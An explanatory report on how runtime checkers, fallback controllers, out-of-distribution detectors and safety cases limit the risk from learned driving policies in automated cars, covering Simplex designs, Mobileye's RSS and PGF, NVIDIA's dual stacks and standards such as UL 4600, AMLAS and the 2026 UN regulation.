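1. The network proposes a steering and braking command.
2. A runtime monitor, here called the checker, works out whether the car could still avoid a collision after carrying out that command.
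3. If it could, the command goes to the steering and brakes.
4. If it couldn't, a fallback controller takes over, usually by braking.

The checker has to step in while the fallback can still succeed. The example car needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so a checker that rejects a command 10 metres from an overturned lorry only makes the crash less severe. The guarantee therefore covers only situations from which the fallback works, and the car has to start in one of them. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van five metres ahead, the car is in a situation the guarantee doesn't cover before the checker can act.

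In an aircraft, the backup controller can often do the whole job of the main one. Bansal and colleagues note that nobody has achieved this for a self-driving car without more or less duplicating its driving software. Designers therefore require the backup only to reach a safe state, not to complete the journey.

### Moving the high ASIL to the checker

A lane-keeping assistant is an example of how this can lower the ASIL required of the main software. Werling and colleagues point out that a driver can't control a violent swerve even with both hands on the wheel, so preventing one is an ASIL D requirement. A limiter that caps the steering can meet this requirement without a camera. The software that finds the lane can then usually be QM, because the driver can correct any steering error the cap allows.

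At Level 3 and above, nobody is watching the road to correct small errors. The car can kill someone by continuing straight ahead, and a fixed steering limit cannot prevent that, so the checker has to detect what is in the lane.

If another component can keep the policy's actions within safe limits, designers may assign the whole ASIL D braking requirement to the checker, the fallback and the brakes, and leave the network at QM. ASIL decomposition allows this split, written D(D) and QM(D). *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the same division, with a monitor responsible for detecting violations and a lower ASIL for the main driving channel. With this split, developers could retrain the network without repeating the ASIL D work on the checker.

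BMW's traffic-jam system has a similar structure. A *comfort channel*, which merges the data from all the sensors, does the ordinary driving. The system also calculates safety constraints separately from each type of sensor, and the car switches to a fallback trajectory if the comfort channel violates two or more of them. In the simplified version that Werling and colleagues analyse, safety does not depend on the comfort channel.

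The split depends on the checker being independent of the network. The network must not be able to stop the checker from running, for example by crashing their shared computer or using up its memory. Bansal and colleagues suggest separate computers, separate groups of processor cores, or a hypervisor, which is software that keeps programs on one machine apart. The checker also needs a route to the brakes that the network can't block. Törngren and colleagues add that both channels must avoid common-cause failures, and that the links between them must not create new ways to fail. They favour transparent, predictable algorithms for the supervisor, partly because these differ from the learned ones in the main channel.

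Even a perfectly independent checker can't prevent unnecessary braking by the network if it can add braking but not cancel it. Unnecessary braking is a separate hazard with its own ASIL. Designers could cap the network's braking at a comfortable level and reserve emergency braking for the checker. This would stop the network from braking hard unnecessarily, but also from braking hard for a danger that the checker missed.

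### A rule for following distance

A checker needs an exact definition of "too close". Mobileye supplies one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that it set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is:

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max))

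Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at b_max or more gently.

Suppose the example car follows another at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). Its designers assume a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s², and a front car that can brake at 8 m/s².

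1. During the response time, the example car travels 7.3 metres and speeds up to 15.4 m/s.
2. It then needs 29.6 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 12.1 metres.
4. The gap has to cover the difference, which is about 25 metres.

Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* compares the formula with the two-second rule that human drivers learn, which would give 28 metres at this speed. If the gap falls below d_min, the car brakes until it restores the gap or stops.

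The rule makes no attempt to predict what the front car will do. It allows for the worst that the front car could do within the stated limits, and the guarantee depends on those limits being right:

| Change to one assumption | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| None | 25 m |
| The car takes 1 second to respond | 39 m |
| The car can brake at only 3 m/s², for example on gravel | 35 m |
| The front car stops dead | 37 m |

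A car that follows the rule exactly and keeps the 25-metre gap on the gravel in this example could still hit the front car at about 28 km/h. If the front car ran into an overturned lorry, it would stop almost instantly, and no limit based on brakes allows for that. The last figure is also the distance at which the car must start responding to a stationary obstacle, because v_f is then zero.

Mobileye presents RSS as a way to reach "zero events" in which the car's driving decisions cause an accident, though another driver who breaks RSS's assumptions can still hit the car. Mobileye accepts that some of these assumptions are a matter of social choice. For example, a child on a fast electric bike might ride out from any gap on a street lined with parked cars. A car that allowed for every speed the child might reach would have to crawl, which human drivers don't do. Mobileye wants regulators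 to set the limit of reasonable risk, and the RSS formula then converts that limit into safe distances.

### A checker with the same blind spot

The RSS formula needs measurements of the gap to the car in front and that car's speed. If the perception system doesn't report an overturned lorry, the checker treats the lane as empty and RSS puts no limit on the car's approach, so the car can hit the lorry without breaking any of the rules. Mobileye deals with such perception errors separately, through redundant sensing, so "zero events" doesn't include them.

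Tests of a checker can easily miss this weakness. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a fallback layer that checks the trajectories of a machine-learned planner. In simulation, adding the layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but increased passive driving, in which the car is too hesitant, by 29.5%. The layer mainly rejected trajectories that left the drivable surface, came too close to other road users or their predicted paths, touched stationary obstacles, or required impossibly abrupt steering.

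These large gains show that a learned planner often makes mistakes that simple rules can catch. But a rule about stationary obstacles can reject a trajectory only if the obstacle is on the checker's list. The 95% measures how well the layer corrects bad plans for objects the car has detected, and it doesn't apply to objects the car has missed.

The example car's network doesn't produce a list of objects, so its checker would need its own way of detecting obstacles, preferably one that doesn't depend on training data.

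### Synergistic Simplex

In May 2026, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, described a design with such a detector. It builds on their earlier *Perception Simplex*, in which a learned system drives and a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with lidar. The safety layer groups lidar points by their geometry, using a conventional algorithm whose behaviour engineers can analyse. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if:

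y ≥ kx + b

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* 0.2 metres, for example, the layer would detect everything at least 1.2 metres high at a distance of 100 metres, including an overturned lorry. The condition doesn't include the type of object, so this holds whether or not any network has trained on overturned lorries.

The same condition sets a maximum safe speed, which depends on the smallest obstacle the designers choose to cover. With these constants, the layer is sure to detect an obstacle half a metre high from 30 metres away. A car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within that distance from 66 km/h. If the designers also want the car to stop for objects 30 centimetres high, guaranteed detection begins at 10 metres and the maximum safe speed drops to 33 km/h.

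Perception Simplex is safe but overcautious. It can only brake to a halt, and it doesn't use lane positions, so it may stop for an obstacle beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the safety layer and the learned system. When the safety layer finds a problem, it first sends the obstacle's position to the learned system and requests a new plan. It checks the new plan and brakes if that is also unsafe. The safety layer also receives lane positions from the learned system, so it can brake for obstacles in the car's lane, only release the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignore those further away.

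Safety engineers normally forbid a safety layer from using a learned component's output. Bansal and colleagues prove that the layer can do so without losing the original guarantee if the function that produces the output is independent of the function the layer protects, meaning that neither feeds the other. Lane detection qualifies because it and the obstacle detector don't use each other's results. An image-cleaning step that feeds the obstacle detector doesn't qualify. If it erased the lorry from the data, a safety layer that used the cleaned data would miss the lorry too.

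This definition leaves out the most worrying kind of dependence. Two functions can satisfy it while sharing sensor data, as lane and obstacle detection do in this design, and one unfamiliar scene can then make both fail. For example, a lorry on its side might hide the lane markings. If the learned system misses the lorry and misplaces the lane, the safety layer may place the lorry in the next lane and only release the accelerator.

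Bansal and colleagues do calculate what happens when both functions fail. Suppose a lane error by itself leads to an unsafe action 10% of the time, an unguarded missed obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. If both errors occur, their formulas give these probabilities of an unsafe action:

| Design | Probability |
|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 91% |
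| Perception Simplex | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | 51% |

They describe the overall increase in risk as marginal, and argue that neither design promises to protect a car with faulty lane detection, because such a car is unsafe in any case. The increase will be marginal if the two errors rarely coincide, but we should expect them to coincide sometimes, because an unfamiliar scene can cause both.

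The experiments paired the safety layer with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model, in the CARLA simulator. The model's actions were recorded on an empty road and replayed with an obstacle present, which guaranteed that the model would not react to it. Each design was run ten times in each test.

| Result | TransFuser++ alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | 10 | 0 | 0 |
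| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Average time for completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

The safety layer prevented every collision, and using lane information avoided most unnecessary stops. Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence by themselves, because the true collision rate could still be up to 26% at 95% confidence. The case for the design depends on the geometric guarantee, and the runs mainly show that the software can implement it.

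TransFuser++ can't accept instructions about obstacles, so the experimenters tested replanning with a different driving system in another simulator, nuPlan. That driving system completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) by changing lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. The experimenters have not yet tested communication in both directions in a single car, real or simulated.

The guarantee also requires working sensors and stationary obstacles, although an obstacle moving away only gives the car more room. It therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road. The test roads had clear weather, daylight and no other traffic. Within those limits, the guarantee is an enforced bound on the failure that the example car's developers couldn't rule out, because the car would stop for an overturned lorry even if its network had never learned to recognise one.

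### How a car might detect unfamiliar scenes

Engineers can also try to detect when the network is unlikely to handle an input well, whatever the reason. An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how unlike the training data each input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The car can then slow down or start its fallback.

One way to score an image is by how far it lies from the training data. Developers take the numbers in one of the network's inner layers, *z*, and compare them with their average over the training images, μ:

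D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

The matrix Σ records how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. With one number, the formula gives the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, an image that produces 18 has a score of 4, so a threshold of 3 would flag it.

An *ensemble* gives another kind of score. Developers train several networks for the same task and measure how much their outputs differ. If four networks command no braking and the fifth commands an emergency stop, the score is high, which is a reason to distrust the networks' outputs in that scene. But the score is low whenever all five agree, even if they are all wrong. This is a concern because, in the experiments on redundant image classifiers, the networks' errors overlapped most when the networks were most confident.

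The distance score has a similar weakness because it depends on features that the network learned for other purposes. If the network's inner layers represent a lorry's white roof much like a pale stretch of road, the distance will be small. The same error then prevents the network from braking and the detector from raising an alarm.

Every threshold trades missed detections against false alarms. Suppose one scene in a million is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes while wrongly flagging 1% of familiar ones. These rates are invented, but they would be respectable in many fields. Over 100 million scenes, the results would be:

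| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes | 95 | 5 |
| Familiar scenes | About 1 million | About 99 million |

There are more than 10,000 false alarms for each correct one, so a car that stopped for every alarm could hardly drive. Raising the alarm threshold reduces the false alarms, but more unfamiliar scenes go undetected.

The detector could instead wait for several suspicious images in a row, but waiting leaves the car less distance to stop. In an illustrative analysis of obstacle detection by Werling and colleagues, waiting for repeated detections caused most of the delay before emergency braking. They couldn't remove the wait because the car would then brake too often for objects that weren't there.

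Developers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary driving, which is plentiful, but the rate of missed detections is much harder to establish. If the detector flags 59 out of 59 unfamiliar scenes, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such scenes. But this applies only to scenes like those 59, which people had to choose. The detector therefore needs its own tests and its own safety argument, which has the same gap as the argument for the driving network. Bansal and colleagues similarly point out that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but don't provide a deterministic guarantee.

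Unfamiliarity is also a poor measure of danger. A system that scores unfamiliarity may give a high score to a bus in a new colour, which needs no response, and a low score to a scene with a child behind a parked car. NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software for automated cars, says in its safety report that it is exploring research into using models that predict how a scene will develop to separate dangerous anomalies from harmless ones.

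### Is it always safe to stop?

The usefulness of a checker or detector depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm. Törngren and colleagues warn that stopping, the obvious response, can be very dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel.

Braking can be dangerous on a city street too. Suppose another driver is following the example car at 50 km/h, 15 metres behind, and needs 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 7 m/s². If the fallback brakes at 8 m/s², that driver hits the car at about 37 km/h. If it brakes at 3 m/s², the driver behind can stop in time, but the example car needs 32 metres to stop and would hit a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead, at about 13 km/h. The right level of braking depends on what is in front, what is behind and how certain the checker's estimates of both are.

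*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines remotely driven cars that brake suddenly if the data connection fails. In a simulation intended as a plausibility check, the probability of a rear-end collision was non-negligible. Under SOTIF, a fallback that can't handle foreseeable situations safely can count as an insufficiency of specification. Developers therefore have to analyse the fallback as a possible source of hazards, as they do ordinary driving.

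Pulling over is often safer, but the fallback then has to find the hard shoulder, check that it is empty, and steer there. Törngren and colleagues therefore want a supervisor that can perform several manoeuvres, from an emergency stop to moving to the side of the road. Each added manoeuvre makes the supervisor more complicated and so harder to verify, which weakens the reason for having one. It also makes the fallback depend more on perception, so a scene that caused the network to make an error may cause the fallback to make one too.

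The fallback's requirements also depend on what has failed. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes cars that should continue driving in a limited way from those that only have to reach a safe stop. A car with a blocked side camera might finish its journey slowly, while one that has lost its main computer may have to stop at once. According to the paper, designers generally don't work out each fallback's requirements for sensors, computers, data links, power supplies and actuators together.

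Sometimes no safe action is left. *The Safety Shell*, an architecture that chooses between several driving channels, depends on a capable fallback planner. If every channel and the fallback face almost immediate danger, the architecture doesn't search for the least harmful option, even when a channel would expose people to less risk than the fallback.

BMW treats frequent fallbacks as a safety problem in themselves. Werling and colleagues describe a team that analyses every minimal-risk manoeuvre across the customer fleet around the clock, with criteria for switching the system off in areas where incidents cluster. In their example of a vehicle partly blocking the lane, the car's own speed accounted for most of the risk, so they limited how much faster it could drive than the traffic in neighbouring lanes. This suggests a way to rely less on the fallback, because a car that is already driving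 more slowly does less harm when it reaches an obstacle, even one that no sensor has detected.

### Mobileye's Primary, Guardian and Fallback

In Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback (PGF) architecture, the Primary proposes how to drive, the Guardian checks whether the proposal is acceptable, and the Fallback takes over if the Guardian rejects it. A majority vote among three subsystems works when the only choice is whether to brake, but there may be no majority when each can propose a different path around a parked van. The Guardian avoids this problem by checking one path at a time.

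Mobileye's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US investors for 2025, states that the system fails only if two subsystems fail at once. The logic supports this claim. If only the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its path and the Fallback drives. If only the Guardian is wrong, it rejects a good path, and the Fallback still drives safely. If only the Fallback is wrong, the car doesn't use it.

Mobileye also claims a "quadratic improvement", meaning that making each subsystem ten times better would make the whole system a hundred times better. As with redundant networks, this works only if the subsystems' errors are almost independent. If neither the Primary nor the Guardian recognises an overturned lorry, the car follows the Primary's path into it, however good the Fallback is.

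*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) places this architecture within a wider safety method, which requires a system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and to eliminate unreasonable risks. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* gives a baby lying on the road as an example of an unreasonable risk, and two simultaneous flat tyres as a reasonable one. Mobileye uses SOTIF methods to remove unreasonable risks that engineers can reproduce on a test track, and relies on PGF for rare errors that are hard to predict or reproduce. An overturned lorry belongs with the unpredictable errors until somebody discovers the weakness, so PGF has to deal with it before anyone can test whether it does.

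In the annual report, Mobileye also says that adding abstractions can turn many out-of-distribution cases into familiar ones without retraining. This is plausible for planning, since a car that has learned to stop for "a large object in the lane" can treat a lorry and a sofa alike. But another part of the system has to detect the object first. Mobileye describes its new imaging radar as having "almost fully independent failure modes" from its cameras, which would help the system detect objects that the cameras miss.

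These are all claims about a design. When Mobileye filed the report in early 2026, it had not yet commercially deployed Chauffeur or Drive, the two products meant to drive without a person watching the road. It had delivered more than 350,000 units of SuperVision, which uses RSS but requires the driver to watch the road throughout. A good record for SuperVision would therefore include the driver's corrections, and couldn't show how often PGF fails without them.

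### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software contains two complete systems side by side. One is a perception and planning stack that the company describes as safety-certified. The other is an end-to-end stack running Alpamayo, a model that takes in images and language and outputs driving actions. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes Alpamayo as paired with independent safety checks.

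At an industry summit in September 2026, NVIDIA product director Matt Cragun described a system in which two stacks each produce a trajectory and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one in real time, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). The latest Alpamayo model has 34 billion parameters, and developers compress it to about 2 billion to run in a car. Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting said at the same summit that most developers now combine rules for safety constraints with end-to-end AI for judging situations.

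In Simplex the checker's decision is final, whereas here an arbitration layer has to choose between two driving stacks whose plans may conflict. Suppose the end-to-end stack plans to drive on and the classical stack plans to stop. The classical stack may have detected an overturned lorry, or it may have mistaken steam for a wall. If the arbitration layer always picks the more cautious trajectory, the car will react to false alarms from either stack. If it picks the trajectory that looks better overall, it needs some way to tell whether the obstacle is real.

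Törngren and colleagues raised this question about redundant channels in 2018, and Guan and colleagues still listed runtime safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving in 2026. Certifying the classical stack doesn't answer it, because limiting the end-to-end stack also depends on the arbitration layer choosing correctly when the two stacks disagree. To measure how reliably it does so, NVIDIA or a car maker would have to collect such disagreements, establish which stack was right in each, and count how often the layer chose the wrong one. That count would still leave out scenes where both stacks fail.

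## What does a safety case for a learned driving policy contain?

In a safety case, developers write down how their evidence combines to support the claim that the car is safe, and what they are assuming. A car maker might have a hazard analysis, millions of kilometres of test driving, a proof about fog and a lidar checker, and still be unable to say whether its car is safe enough to sell, because each supports a different conclusion under different conditions. With a learned policy, much depends on the assumptions, because they include everything the developers believe about conditions nobody tested.

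### Claims, arguments and evidence

Most safety cases use one of two notations. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), a *claim* is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the brakes respond within 0.2 seconds". *Evidence* is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test log. An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, justifies the claim above it.

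Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents the same reasoning as a tree. Goals at the top branch into smaller goals, a "strategy" box explains each split, and evidence sits at the bottom. GSN also has symbols for *context*, the conditions in which a goal is meant to hold, and for *assumptions*, which the developers treat as true without proving them. A diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet.

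Using either notation does not test the content of a safety case. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the British self-driving company Wayve, note that GSN offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Some developers draw the tree at the end of a project, to document decisions they have already made.

### A fragment for the braking goal

Suppose the example car's developers can tolerate two missed obstacles in every million blocked lanes, the limit that followed from the earlier SOTIF criterion. Part of their safety case might look like this:

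| Element | Content | Depends on the training distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | The risk that the car fails to brake for an obstacle in its lane is acceptably low | Yes, through claim 3 |
| Context | Urban streets, dry daylight, up to 50 km/h | No |
| Argument | The car misses an obstacle only if its equipment fails or its network gives a wrong output | No |
| Claim 2 | The computer, conventional software and brakes carry out the network's commands | No |
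| Evidence for claim 2 | Fault-injection tests, component failure rates, ISO 26262 development records | No |
| Claim 3 | The network misses at most two in every million blocked lanes | Yes |
| Evidence for claim 3 | 1.5 million recorded blocked lanes, none missed | Yes |
| Assumption A | The recordings contain obstacles in the same proportions as the streets where the car will drive | Yes |
| Assumption B | The network in the car is the version that the developers tested | No |

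The evidence for claim 3 depends on the training distribution because developers usually split one collection of recordings into training and test sets. If the collection has no overturned lorries, the test set won't have any either.

A test on 1.5 million blocked lanes without a miss does support a limit of two misses per million at 95% confidence, but claim 3 also depends on assumption A. If the network misses every overturned lorry and these make up one blocked lane in a million, claim 3 is true. In a city where overturned lorries are ten times as common, the network's miss rate is five times the limit, although nothing else in the tree has changed.

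The developers could add a branch that depends less on the data. Claim 4 might be that a lidar checker stops the car for any stationary obstacle above a certain height, whatever the network does. Its evidence would be the geometric analysis of the detector, measurements of the lidar and tests of the brakes, none of which depends on the training distribution. The claim would need its own assumptions, including that the obstacle isn't moving and that the network can't block the checker's commands.

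A safety case could also include a proof about the network as evidence. The steering proof, for example, supports only a claim about blended images. The step from those blends to real fog is unproved, so the tree would show it as a box with no evidence.

### What the templates require for unknown conditions

Developers rarely design such a tree from scratch. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and operation. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists topics that the safety case has to address, and for many of them, a developer must justify any omission in writing. It also requires an assessment by people independent of the development team. It doesn't prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for driving.

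UL 4600 deals with unknown conditions largely through feedback. Developers pair their claims with *safety performance indicators*, measurements from the road that can show a claim to be false. For claim 3, an indicator could count how often the lidar checker braked because the network hadn't. If that happened in more than two of every million blocked lanes, the claim would be in doubt even if the network had done well on the recordings.

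AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published by the University of York in 2021, covers only the learned component. Its lead author, Hawkins, also wrote the traffic-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the component's role to installing it in the vehicle, and supplies a ready-made GSN argument for each. Developers must justify that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and test the finished model on data not used to develop it. To handle conditions they didn't foresee, they must also log the model's errors and check during operation that their main assumptions still hold.

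Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for concentrating on development. It supports monitoring after release but doesn't fully address a component that adapts while in use. Engineers also have to apply it mostly by hand, and producing convincing evidence about data quality and robustness takes a lot of work.

ISO/PAS 8800's clause on assurance arguments is broader than AMLAS but narrower than UL 4600. Developers argue that the AI system meets its safety requirements and that the remaining risk from wrong outputs is acceptable, and the vehicle's overall safety case then uses that argument. Much of the evidence comes from meeting the document's requirements for data and for reporting weaknesses. The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 continues after release, when developers monitor how the AI system behaves and change it based on data from the road.

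Waymo published its approach to safety cases in 2023. The top claim is that each software release is free of unreasonable risk. Waymo looks for hazards in the system's architecture, in its driving behaviour and in the running of the service, such as a passenger leaving a door open. It also assesses how credible each argument and its evidence are. Waymo predicts the risk before a release and afterwards compares the prediction with what happens on the road. The paper describes this method but does not include the safety case itself, so outsiders can assess the crash record but not the argument for a given release.

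| Template | What the safety case is about | Main provision for unknown conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The whole vehicle and its operation | Indicators from the road that can falsify a claim |
| AMLAS | One learned component | Logging errors and monitoring assumptions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An AI system within a vehicle | An argument about remaining risk, revised after release |
| Waymo | Each release of a driving service | Comparing predicted with observed risk |

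All four therefore rely heavily on discovering unknown conditions after the car is on the road. This works well for weaknesses that show up often. If the example car's fleet drives 100 million km a year and meets an overturned lorry every 10 million km, its developers will discover the problem after about five weeks on average. But they will discover it through a crash or a near miss, because nothing in the templates limits how the network responds the first time. If the remaining weaknesses form a heavy tail of very rare ones, most won't come up even once.

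### The SimLingo patterns

Researchers have begun to write safety cases for driving models that process language. SimLingo, for example, is a *vision-language-action* (VLA) model, which takes in camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions and a commentary. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, March 2026) proposes two reusable argument patterns for such models. One is for arguing that the model rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

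The patterns come from a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of SimLingo. The analysis defines five functions for SimLingo, including processing camera information properly, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. It lists nine situations: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. It rates the effect of each malfunction in each situation and sets safety goals for the most important hazards.

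Ordinary HARA covers only hazardous events, so the analysis also includes "safe events", which describe what should happen when the model follows a harmless instruction. The patterns also draw on situations from LMDrive, another language-based driving model, so that they apply more generally. An engineer fills in the placeholders in a pattern and keeps splitting the goals until evidence can support each one.

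The top goal of the resulting safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The stated context is the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the only sensor and other vehicles and pedestrians behaving randomly, so the safety case does not cover real roads.

Yu and colleagues mainly contribute the structure of the argument. They cite the good scores of language-based driving models on CARLA's public leaderboard, but they do not report how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions. They present both instruction branches as partial and leave several claims to future work, including that the model copes with ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions, conflicting inputs, and uncertainty.

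The most important claim for the example car would be that SimLingo processes camera information properly. Yu and colleagues include this claim as a top-level goal but develop only the branches about instructions, which rely on it. They recognise that whether an instruction is safe depends on the context, but the nine situations describe only what the car is doing and leave out obstacles in its way. "Keep going" is safe on a clear road but dangerous in front of an overturned lorry, so a model that fails to detect the lorry will accept the instruction and appear to have followed the pattern correctly.

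Yu and colleagues explain that SimLingo must accept safe instructions so that the car can reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. This makes sense in a simulator that scores each drive, but a developer who reused the pattern for a real car would need a different justification, because refusing a harmless instruction to overtake is usually safe on a real road.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

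One way to expose such gaps is to write the objections into the safety case. A *defeater* is a recorded reason why an argument might fail. Developers can refute it with evidence, change the design so that it no longer applies, or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Here are some possible defeaters for claim 3:

| Defeater | Possible response |
|---|---|
| The test recordings come from the same drives as the training data | Record new ones with another fleet, in other cities |
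| The recordings contain no vehicles lying on their sides | Collect or simulate some, and test the network on them |
| The network has changed since the test | Repeat the test for every release |
| There is a kind of obstacle that nobody has listed | Add a checker that doesn't need to recognise it, or accept the risk |

The last one is different because testing can't refute it. After any number of tests on listed obstacles, a reviewer can still raise it.

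Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters a central part of *Assurance 2.0*, their revision of the CAE approach. It also restricts arguments to five kinds of step, which Chen and colleagues set out. In the braking example, they would look like this:

- *Concretion* makes a vague claim specific, so "acceptably low risk" becomes "at most two misses per million blocked lanes".
- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, here equipment failures and wrong outputs.
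- *Substitution* replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, so "the network brakes for obstacles on the street" becomes "the network brakes for obstacles in the recordings".
- *Calculation* derives a number, here the limit of two per million from 1.5 million lanes without a miss.
- *Evidence incorporation* brings in the test log.

The training distribution enters the safety case at the substitution step, where the developers replace a claim about streets with a claim about recordings. Assurance 2.0 requires a *side claim* to justify each such step. The developers would have to state Assumption A as a side claim and support it with its own evidence, rather than leave it in a footnote.

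Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished safety case to give *indefeasible* confidence in its conclusion, which means that no credible new information would overturn it. A developer could reach that standard for claim 2, about the computer and brakes. It is hard to see how anyone could reach it for claim 3, since a single photograph of an unfamiliar obstacle that the network ignores would be credible new information against it. A weaker claim that stated the remaining doubt could meet the standard, but someone would then have to decide whether that doubt is acceptable.

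Chen and colleagues try to make the search for claims and defeaters more systematic. They split the development of an end-to-end driving system into three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and the period after release), and then into smaller stages. At each stage they consider six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. They record the results in spreadsheet templates, which software can turn into diagrams.

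They present this as a way to identify a complete set of safety arguments. The headings can show a team that it forgot, for example, the people who label the images. But a team can fill in "environment" at every stage without thinking of an overturned lorry, so the list of conditions can still be incomplete. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring confidence, handling defeaters in practice and avoiding confirmation bias are still difficult in Assurance 2.0.

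### Do safety cases create false confidence?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias (the tendency to look for support for what one already believes) because the people writing them set out to show that a system is safe. She thinks safety engineers should try to show that it is unsafe. The developers already believe in their design, so another team gathering support for it adds little.

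In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger. The safety case left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

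A fleet of driverless cars could easily produce the same assumption after 100 million km without a serious crash.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have people close to the aircraft write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases". Supporters also point out that confirmation bias affects any method in which people judge their own work, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. Defeaters directly address Leveson's criticism because authors must argue against their own case. But authors who write their own defeaters may choose ones they can refute. Independent reviewers are more likely to raise difficult ones if they have enough time, knowledge and access to the data.

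In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues examined real safety arguments from several industries and found enough faulty reasoning to build a catalogue of common fallacies. Bad arguments therefore do get into finished safety cases, but the study doesn't show what share of the flaws a typical reviewer catches, which an authority relying on review would most want to know.

Attempts to quantify a reviewer's confidence have also done poorly. Suppose a safety case has 30 essential steps and a reviewer is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 30 steps hold is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If the same mistake would undermine every step, the chance could be as high as 99%, and in the least favourable case it is 70%. It depends on how the doubts are related, which the reviewer usually doesn't know. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed the published techniques for calculating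 confidence in 2017 and found that they could give implausible results. Most of the techniques' inventors had tested them only on illustrative examples.

Consumer Reports (2026), the American product-testing organisation, warned the US road safety regulator in February that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly steps in once those vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports therefore asked that either the agency or outside experts independently assess the safety claims.

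### What the 2026 UN regulation demands

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first international rules on fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, belongs to a separate treaty whose members include the United States. Both cover systems that perform the whole driving task and exclude driver assistance.

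According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the central rule in the January draft is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must demonstrate this in a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Under the UN Regulation, the approval authority reviews the safety case. Members of the treaty behind that regulation recognise each other's approvals, so one authority's judgement can give a manufacturer access to many markets.

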